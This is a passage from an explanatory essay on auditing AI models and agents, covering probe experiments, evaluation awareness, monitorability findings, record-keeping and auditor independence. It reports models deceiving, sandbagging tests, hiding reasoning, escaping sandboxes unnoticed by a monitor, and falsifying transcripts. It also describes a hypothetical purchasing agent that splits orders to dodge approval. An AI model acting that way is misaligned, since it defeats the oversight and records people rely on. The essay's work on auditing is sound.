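Documentation gives an auditor the developer's own account of what it intended, tested and found. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has admitted that although the company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) singles out this remark as describing the limit of all such documents.

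Information about training can show where a behaviour came from. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. An auditor who saw only the finished model would have to guess when it started evading checks.

For an agent, the auditor also needs access to the system as the operator runs it, with its tools, memory, instructions and permissions. The caterer's model, for example, cannot place orders in a chat window without tools, so testing it there would not show whether it splits them.

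The number of tests matters because an agent's worst faults may be rare. Suppose an agent splits orders on one night in 100. An auditor who simulates 100 nights has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99 to the power of 100), and needs about 300 to bring that chance below 5%. Each simulated night may take hundreds of steps, and someone has to pay for them and read the results. Reading the results alone can take a lot of work, as METR's researchers found at OpenAI.

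### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how far some of these resources can replace one another. For each audit question, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that answers the question from whatever the auditor can see of the model. They varied three resources together: access to the model, data (the number of queries), and computing power (the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the probe). The probe first saw only the model's output, then its internal scores, and then its hidden layers, added one at a time starting with the layer nearest the output.

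Each combination of access and number of queries was run 64 times with different random choices, and contour lines were drawn through the combinations that performed equally well. If one line includes both a combination with much access and few queries and one with little access and many queries, an auditor can trade access for queries, or the reverse. Where the lines run parallel to an axis, more of the resource on that axis does not improve performance.

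| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 open language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications to accept or reject. Its fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people, |E[f(x) | group 1] − E[f(x) | group 0]|. The researchers trained some classifiers to narrow this gap and others to widen it, so that the probe had a wide range of gaps to estimate. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and with moderately large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.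 The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little need to examine the model's internals.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers made the substitution hard to spot by choosing the nearest input that produced the opposite prediction with similar confidence. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rank a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one (the AUROC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the internal score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. This result suggests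 that outputs alone may not expose a developer that cheats in a similar way by secretly sending an auditor's queries to a better-behaved model.

For the third task, the researchers used existing transcripts from Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether statements were true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the instructions. Access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

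More transcripts could almost make up for a lack of access to hidden layers here. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. However, how well transcripts substituted for layers varied between models. From the reply text alone, the score was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, and Mistral was the only model for which more transcripts could fully replace the missing layers. A legal minimum based on Gemma would therefore leave an auditor of Mistral with too little to work with.

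The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. In one kind, a model denied knowing an answer when the user had announced a harmful purpose. In another, a model under pressure gave a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. For lies under pressure, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Extra transcripts usually made this slightly worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

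### From small models to frontier agents

The classifiers in the first two tasks take five numbers as input and have fewer than 1,000 parameters. The language models are far larger, but they only gave short replies to test questions and did not use tools or work for hours. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-offs may differ for large models and other audit questions. They trained their probes using known correct answers, but nobody has a labelled collection of a frontier agent's lies. Their contour charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen by score on the test data, so a real auditor could not count on matching those results.

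The exact numbers therefore don't belong in a statute. The finding that different questions need different access is more secure, because it depends mainly on where the information is. No number of queries will reveal something that leaves no trace in the outputs, whatever the model's size. The failure to detect unfamiliar lies probably also occurs in larger models, and may be worse for agents, which can deceive in many more ways than by answering a true-or-false question wrongly.

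The experiments did not test access to weights or training data. An auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025 provides some evidence on both. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, and a team limited to the API, the interface that customers use, did not. The successful team had both resources, so the comparison cannot show which one made the difference. It does show that black-box auditors can miss a model's hidden objective even when they are looking for one. White-box access helped less in a study by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in which deception detectors with access to a model's internals only slightly outperformed those without it.

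### Models that recognise a test

An audit is useful only if the model behaves during it much as it does at work. "Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to recognise a test. The model may mention that it is being tested, or its recognition may be visible only in its activations. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in a test and act differently afterwards. Models may also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, according to an Anthropic risk report described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

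The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its results indicate that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model's written reasoning reveals less than it used to. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. In another test, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude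 Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these figures, write that some of this weakening has been faster than they anticipated. AISI had already looked at how auditing, monitoring and the investigation of incidents might deteriorate, drawing on 25 interviews with experts, in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

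Researchers do not yet know how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's activations during automated behavioural audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Recognising a test does not necessarily make a model behave better. OpenAI found that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still somewhat useful for comparing models.

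White-box access helps most when a model recognises a test and doesn't mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. An auditor who read only the outputs would have missed nearly all of this awareness. An auditor who read the activations might catch more, though Goyal and colleagues' results on unfamiliar lies are a reason not to rely on a single detector.

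Unannounced inspections are less useful for a model than for a hotel or a junkyard. They stop the company from preparing, but the model can still recognise a test from its contents, such as suppliers with no history or an obstacle that seems designed to invite misconduct. Auditors can make such clues rarer by building tests from copies of real work, and can compare the results with samples of the agent's behaviour outside tests.

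### Developers' objections and some replies

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. Even black-box access can expose trade secrets. Outsiders have used ordinary queries to work out characteristics of a model, extract parts of its training data and train competing models on its answers. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Training data and customer records may also contain private information, such as other people's emails in the caterer's case.

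An auditor can examine weights without taking a copy, by working on the company's premises or in a secured environment that lets tests in and only agreed results out. The company also may not have to give access to the whole model. In the lie-detection task, access to one hidden layer gave nearly all the benefit of full access, so a developer and an auditor testing for lies might reasonably agree on one layer and more queries instead.

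If the developer controls the secured environment, it could see the test questions and train its next model to pass them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly badly, and explore solutions based on cryptography and special hardware. In principle, cryptography could let a developer prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. That would make it much harder to substitute answers as in the second experiment, but it would not show why the model gave the answer.

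### Evaluators inside the company

A third reply is to let auditors work alongside the developer's staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation.

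Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. It added METR in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system with only METR at the top. Evaluators in the middle receive less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval, while those at the bottom, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need its permission. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything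 relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

The arrangement lets an auditor follow a model through training and ask the people who built it what they were doing, which a short visit does not allow. It also makes the auditor more dependent on the company. Reuters found that the measures under discussion to protect trade secrets included having company staff observe evaluators at work and preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both would weaken the audit, because employees may speak less freely with a colleague watching and an evaluator confined to one company cannot compare it with its competitors. Reuters' sources said that until early October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its discussions,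 and OpenAI said that it did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports.

In October Anthropic said it would request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Three weeks later METR published its first major report under the new conditions, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But the report states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from speeding up other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, say that redactions had taken place and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

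Disclosing redactions is considerably better than editing silently. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that the developers are doing something good but have not given the full access an employee would have, because they have intellectual property to hide.

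Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but bank supervisors answer to a public authority, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions for such placements. Without a law, an evaluator has no right to stay after becoming inconvenient to the company. Amodei's proposed legislation could make the access compulsory, but Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who doubts that Anthropic will support a strong bill when one comes up.

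### The purchasing agent: model or settings?

Suppose the catering company and its developer disagree about why the agent split the £12,000 order into three. The company blames the model, which the developer updated a week earlier. The developer points to the company's instructions, which tell the agent never to let a delivery run late, even though an employee often takes two days to approve a large order.

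To find out whether the settings or the update caused the agent to split orders, the auditor needs the company's instructions and permissions, copies of that night's stock records and emails, a dummy bank connection, and black-box access to the model from before and after the update. The auditor can then rerun the night 100 times with each version of the model, first with the original instructions and then with instructions that allow late deliveries. If both versions split orders about equally often under the original instructions and stop when the instructions change, the settings caused the problem. If only the new version splits orders, whatever the instructions, the update caused it.

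The auditor may well find that the update and the instructions caused the fault together. For example, the agent might split the order in 70 of 100 runs with the new model and the original instructions, but in no more than three with any other combination. In that case, either company could have prevented the fault. The auditor could establish all this without seeing the model's weights, because the question is what the agent does under different conditions.

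White-box access is useful for investigating whether the model recognised that splitting the order would avoid the need for the employee's approval. The model might have written this in its reasoning, but AISI's results show how much models can do without writing it down, so not finding it there would prove little. Training records could show whether the developer had rewarded the model for finishing tasks without asking. Both questions matter more to the developer's other customers than to the dispute over this order.

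The comparison is possible only if the developer kept the old version. If the developer has deleted that version, the auditor can still test the instructions but not the update, and the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Putting that burden on the developer would be fair, since nobody else could have kept the evidence.

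## Records that show what an agent did

An auditor can rerun a night's purchasing to learn how often a model splits an order under given conditions. But if the model splits the order in 70 runs out of 100, the auditor still doesn't know whether it did so on 11 November. Running a model leaves its weights unchanged, so even an auditor with white-box access won't find a trace of past orders in them. The original inputs may also be gone, because a supplier has updated a price list or someone has deleted an email.

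An agent's settings show which tools it could use and when it was supposed to ask for approval, but only a record made at the time can show what it did.

Several systems keep records of what an agent did. The agent's own log usually lists the messages it read, the tools it called and the answers it got, and sometimes its reasoning. Only this log shows how the agent got from next week's bookings to an order for 40 kilos of beef. A permission grant records that someone allowed the agent to do something. In a well-designed system, the grant comes from an authorisation server, a separate program that issues and checks permissions. Outside systems keep logs too. A bank records payments, and a mail gateway, the server that a company's outgoing email passes through, records deliveries. A record is independent if it comes from a system that the agent does not control and that is separate from the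 agent's own log.

The agent's log is the most detailed of these records and the easiest for an auditor to misjudge. METR reported that agents falsified parts of some transcripts in the July 2026 incident. An auditor should treat any log that an agent can influence as the agent's own account, and look for confirmation elsewhere. Storing the log where the agent cannot edit it helps only if the agent does not decide what goes into it.

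### What makes a claim checkable

Companies tend to describe their controls in sentences like "a person approves every large payment". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a sentence as it stands. Under Zhao's test, a claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records, and both sides must agree on all this before anyone looks at them. Otherwise a company that discovers a violation could say it had meant an older version of the policy.

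Zhao borrows the idea from accountancy, where an accountant must ask, before accepting certain engagements, whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence will be available. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test. Records can't settle some more specific claims either. For example, a log can show where an email was sent, but its fields don't show whether the text revealed someone's identity.

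An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the violation is an omission, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the missing item must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records capture every action in scope, and all of those actions conform. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

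### November's payments

Three orders of £4,000 each comply with the catering company's original limit of £5,000 an order, so an audit against that limit would find no breach, even though the orders worried everyone. Suppose that on 1 November the company adopted version 2 of its policy, which requires an employee's prior approval if the agent pays one supplier more than £5,000 in total in a day. The approval must name the supplier and the amount.

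The company and an auditor agree to test the claim that all the agent's payments to suppliers in November met version 2. The agent writes its own log. An authorisation server run by an IT contractor records approvals, the bank records payments, and the agent cannot alter either record. Most of the month's payments are small and match the agent's log, but four days need a closer look.

| Day | Bank's record | Agent's log | Approval record | Did the payments meet the policy? |
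|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | £7,200 to a butcher | One payment, with an approval number | £7,200 to the butcher, two hours earlier | Supported |
| 11 November | Three payments of £4,000 to a wine merchant | Three payments, and a note that a manager agreed in the chat window | Complete, with no approval | Contradicted |
| 18 November | £6,500 to a dairy | One payment, without an approval number | Lost when the contractor changed servers | Undecidable |
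| 25 November | £5,800 to a fishmonger | No entry | Complete, with no approval | Undecidable |

The payment to the butcher is easy, because three separate writers recorded the same thing.

The bank's record shows that the money left the account on 11 November, the agent's log shows that the agent sent it, and the approval record, which is complete, contains no approval for it. The note about the chat window doesn't change the verdict, because the agent's own software wrote it and the policy requires an approval on the server. The manager may have agreed, so the finding is only that the payments broke the policy. It doesn't establish whether anyone acted dishonestly or who is legally responsible.

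An employee may also have approved the dairy payment, but the record that would show it no longer exists. The auditor should report the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the missing record does not prove that nobody approved the payment.

The fishmonger's payment is undecidable for a different reason. The company's bookkeeper uses the same bank login as the agent. The agent may have paid without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or the bookkeeper may have paid, in which case the claim doesn't cover it. If the agent had its own login, the bank's records would show which of them paid.

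The records for 11 November alone contradict the claim about the whole of November. Without that day, the claim would still be undecidable, because it is supported only if every payment conforms, and two are in doubt. A dishonest operator therefore has a reason to lose records, since the claim would become undecidable if the approval record for 11 November disappeared. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty in such cases but does not answer. Treating every gap as a violation would punish the caterer for its contractor's clumsy server move, while ignoring gaps would reward deletion. A separate penalty for failing to keep a required record seems better, provided that it is larger than the penalty for the violation the record might have exposed.

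Zhao's example, about a firm whose agent emails documents, is also invented, and nobody has tested the method on a real agent. To test it properly, researchers would plant known violations, remove some of the records, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict, including "undecidable". Until then, it is hard to say how long an audit would take or how often ordinary auditors would get it wrong.

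### Why support needs more than the agent's log

Financial auditors check that the books are complete and that someone authorised the payments. These checks are harder with AI agents, because an agent often writes the only record of what it did and may also record its own approvals. Zhao sets out three conditions for the evidence: an independent record must cover the agent's actions, each authorisation must be tied to the exact action, and the records must be complete as well as unaltered.

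Zhao also proves that, under certain assumptions, no reliable rule can return "supported" without them. Zhao assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their records but never invent any. Zhao also assumes that independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot change those records.

The proofs all use the same step, which compares two possible Novembers, w₁ and w₂, that leave identical records, so R(w₁) = R(w₂). The claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂. An auditor who sees only the records has to give the same verdict in both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁.

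Coverage means that there is evidence of every action within the claim's scope. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which shows two approved payments. The log would look the same if the agent had also made a third payment without approval and not logged it, but the bank statement would include that payment. The auditor can check the log against the statement to confirm that the recorded payments happened, and the statement against the log to find any that the agent left out. This works only if every payment goes through that bank account. If the agent also has a company credit card, the auditor needs the card statements too.

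Authorisation has to cover the details that determine what an action does. For a payment, these are at least the recipient and the amount. If the server recorded only that an employee had allowed "a payment to a supplier", the entry would look the same whether the employee had agreed to £500 or £7,200. Zhao notes that a draft standard for agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, rightly does not treat a confirmation in the agent's own interface as authorisation by itself. But the draft's minimum list of fields for an audit log includes the requested action and omits details such as the recipient.

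An employee can approve 20 invoices at once instead of one at a time, if the approval lists each supplier and amount. Approving them together may even be safer, since people who have to confirm one action after another tend to stop reading. But neither form of approval shows that the employee understood what the agent was about to do.

The difference between integrity and completeness matters most when a company advertises "tamper-proof logs". A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the agent wrote them. One way to protect integrity is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the one before. Changing an old entry breaks the chain. If an outsider also keeps a recent hash, the company cannot rebuild the whole chain without being detected. But these checks cannot show that the log is complete, because they will still succeed if the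 agent never logged a payment.

In an experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The sample is small, and the experiment doesn't measure how often real errors occur. But the hash chain failed because of how it works, so a larger experiment would be unlikely to change that result.

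Zhao's assumption that the audited party never invents an action looks too generous for agents that falsify transcripts. The proofs that support is impossible still hold without it, because inventing entries only gives the agent another way to mislead. A finding of violation is more vulnerable if the assumption fails, so it should rest on evidence such as the bank's record of 11 November, not on the agent's log alone.

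A record's independence also depends on who can change it in practice. If the caterer's agent had an administrator's password for the approval server, the server's log would be no better than the agent's own. A small company may have no separate IT team to run such a server, so its best independent records are probably those that its bank and suppliers already keep.

### Duties to keep records

European law will require some operators to keep logs, though later than first planned. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Annex III includes employment, education and credit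 assessment, according to the National Law Review. The requirement was originally due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but Parliament and the member states postponed it through an amendment that took effect six days before that date.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the Act's matching duty on the company that provides the system. If a third company hosts the agent and holds its logs, the operator and the provider might each argue that the logs are outside their control. Six months may also be too short if a fault is discovered only in the annual accounts.

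The larger gap is in what the logs must contain. Article 12 prescribes specific fields, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results, only for certain biometric identification systems. For other high-risk systems it sets only general aims for what to log, and it does not require an independent record. An operator could therefore comply and still be unable to support a claim about its agent. The catering company probably has no duty under Article 12, because buying food is not among the high-risk uses, but it would have one if it used an agent to screen job applicants.

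The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, to which experts from 13 countries contributed, makes auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. Authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Under the principles, companies that build agents should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. Operators should protect those logs against tampering and use them to respond to incidents. Such a log would be far more useful to the caterer's auditor than a list of actions, because the parameters of a tool call include details such as the recipient and amount. But the principles are not binding, and even a very detailed log needs an independent record to show that it is complete.

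### Registering an agent to an owner

Even a good record is of limited use if nobody can tell which agent it concerns. According to The Legal 500, the ICO suggested in its October call for evidence that organisations register each agent to an owner and give it a set purpose, permissions and capabilities. The ICO also expects them to be able to tell when an agent is operating and to reconstruct what happened if it behaves unexpectedly.

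At the catering company, the entry might name the purchasing manager as owner, buying food and drink as the purpose, and £5,000 a day per supplier as the spending limit. If the agent also had its own bank login, the auditor would know who paid the fishmonger. A supplier harmed by the agent could also use the register to find someone to complain to. The register is less suited to agents that create short-lived helpers for single tasks, because an employee cannot sensibly register hundreds of helpers a day. It would be more practical to register the parent agent and have each helper carry the parent's identifier.

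In the United States, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed something similar in the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for controlling agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, the standards would help organisations keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one without relying on the vendor's word, monitor them in real time, and cut off their access at any moment. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that NIST would have a year after enactment to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs.

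The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would press federal contractors to meet them. Reports conflict on whether the bill has been formally introduced. Gottheimer's office announced on 9 September that the two had introduced it, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* listed it in mid-September among bills not yet formally introduced.

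Gottheimer says the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent", according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. Gottheimer's other comparison, to a licence plate, is closer, because a driver has to pass a test and an agent would not have to, as with Estonia's agent code. A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner would go a little further by creating a registry of trusted agents at the FTC, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

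If the Stop Rogue AI Act passes, much will depend on how NIST interprets "tamper-proof logs". A standard that required only signatures and hash chains would protect the integrity of log entries but wouldn't detect actions that were never logged. Zhao suggests that standards bodies ask each operator to name a second system, such as a gateway or an authorisation server, to record every type of consequential action, and to compare the two records routinely.

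### The privacy cost of a full log

A complete log of the purchasing agent's work would contain much of what it read, including customers' allergies, an employee's message about a sick child and the bank details of suppliers who are sole traders. None of these people agreed to let an auditor read this information, and a thief would find it all in one place. The ICO says research is still needed on how much personal information, and what type, is needed to govern agents.

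Zhao says little about privacy, but recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on who can see it and how long the operator keeps it. To test the November claim, the auditor needs suppliers, amounts, times and approvals, but not information about anyone's allergies. The mail gateway in Zhao's example logs a hash of each attachment instead of the file itself, which still lets an auditor confirm that the agent sent the approved file. Hashes protect short pieces of information less well, because someone who obtains the hash of a phone number can try every possible number until one matches.

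A slim record works well when the auditor knows the question in advance, but it is much less useful after an unexpected failure, when the clue may be in an email that nobody thought worth keeping. One compromise would be to keep the full log for a few weeks and the slim record for years, and to require the operator to preserve everything as soon as it learns of an incident or receives an audit demand. Faults that take months to notice would still be harder to explain. That loss is probably acceptable for an agent that buys food, but could well be unacceptable for one that decides on loans, where a mistake may not surface for years.

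### Agents that delegate to other firms' agents

Suppose an employee at a caterer approves spending £8,000 with a wholesaler. The caterer's purchasing agent places the order with the wholesaler's agent, which books delivery through a haulier's agent. The haulier then charges the caterer £600 for a night delivery, and the purchasing agent pays because the amount is below its limit. It is unclear whether anyone at the caterer agreed to the charge.

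The caterer's approval record names only the wholesaler. The haulier has a request from the wholesaler's agent, and the wholesaler may have a message in which the purchasing agent accepted "any delivery option". To reconstruct the decision, an auditor needs records from all three companies and a common identifier to connect them. The caterer might have access to the wholesaler's records under their contract, but it has no contract with the haulier.

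Zhao leaves responsibility across such chains to future work. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent. That works inside one company, but here each company runs its own agent and nobody coordinates all three.

Signed permissions may solve part of the problem. Each agent could pass on a permission stating who gave it and the amount and purposes it covers, and the next agent could refuse any request that went beyond it. The haulier's agent would then have seen that the approval did not cover a night delivery. But it would still have had a commercial reason to accept the job, and a signed permission does not oblige the haulier to show its records to the caterer's auditor. Requiring that access would take a contract between all three companies or a statute that lets an auditor follow a transaction from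 one company to the next, and neither is common today.

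## Who audits, and what makes an auditor independent

An auditor who can read all three companies' records must also be willing to report what they show. Suppose the catering company hires a local accountancy firm to check November's payments, and the firm finds that the payments of 11 November broke the policy. The company may repair the agent, but it may also hire a different firm next year, and every firm that wants the work knows this. Looking for a lenient auditor is called auditor shopping, or evaluator shopping when a developer looks for a lenient group to test its model.

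Government inspectors do not depend on the company for income or for permission to enter, and they can hold security clearances. But they are usually few, and they answer to politicians who may want the industry to grow. An auditor hired by the company can start within weeks and often knows the business well, but may lose the client by reporting too much. If the state licenses private auditors, the company still pays them, but a public authority can put a bad auditor out of business.

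Non-profit researchers can refuse fees but still depend on companies for access, as METR's worry about future invitations showed. AI systems can review logs that would take people months to read, but they may have the same weaknesses as the agent they are checking.

American developers mostly choose their own auditors at present. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a policy group, wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer, but companies could still pick their own auditors under such a requirement.

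### The market for audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies pick their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections had seemed unable to enforce the pollution standards. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, sample its waste water and boiler smoke, and report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

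The system's written rules were strict. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

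Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board for two years to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to submit audits in two industrial regions. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned an auditor by lot and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Technicians from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500.

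Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the values they invented were just below it. The new arrangement reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants they had been assigned, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

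About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the Board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone repeats a few of their readings. If the fee does not cover the cost of sampling, an assigned auditor still has a reason to skip it. Without repeat readings, a plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor. The researchers also have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself.

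### From factories to AI models

The findings about money probably apply to AI too. A developer with a release date has as much reason as a textile factory to prefer a lenient auditor, and a small evaluation firm may badly need the contract. A public agency could collect a fee from every developer, pay evaluators from those fees and decide who audits whom.

Repeating an auditor's measurements is harder for AI agents than for pollution on some questions and easier on others. Pollutants in a water sample are measured in units against a legal limit, and a second technician with the same equipment should get a similar number. Two competent evaluators can read the same transcript and disagree about whether a model meant to deceive anyone. But a developer can preserve the exact version of a model for a second test, which is impossible with smoke that has blown away. If the first auditor reports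 that an agent split orders on 12 of 100 simulated nights, a second auditor can run the same nights again and should get a similar count. An agency could pay for accuracy on questions like this, but would have trouble doing so on questions about a model's intentions.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were working in Gujarat. If only three groups were able to examine a frontier model, choosing among them at random would offer much less protection, especially if one had worked for the developer before. Changing auditors often would also waste knowledge, because it takes months to learn how a developer trains its models. The Gujarat design may therefore suit operators better than developers. Thousands of companies could soon run purchasing agents much like the caterer's, and an ordinary accountant with some training could check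 their payments against a written policy.

Honest reports had an effect in Gujarat because the Board was already punishing plants and could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity. Assigned auditors would tell the public more about AI agents, but without a comparable threat there is little reason to expect the agents to improve as the factories did.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

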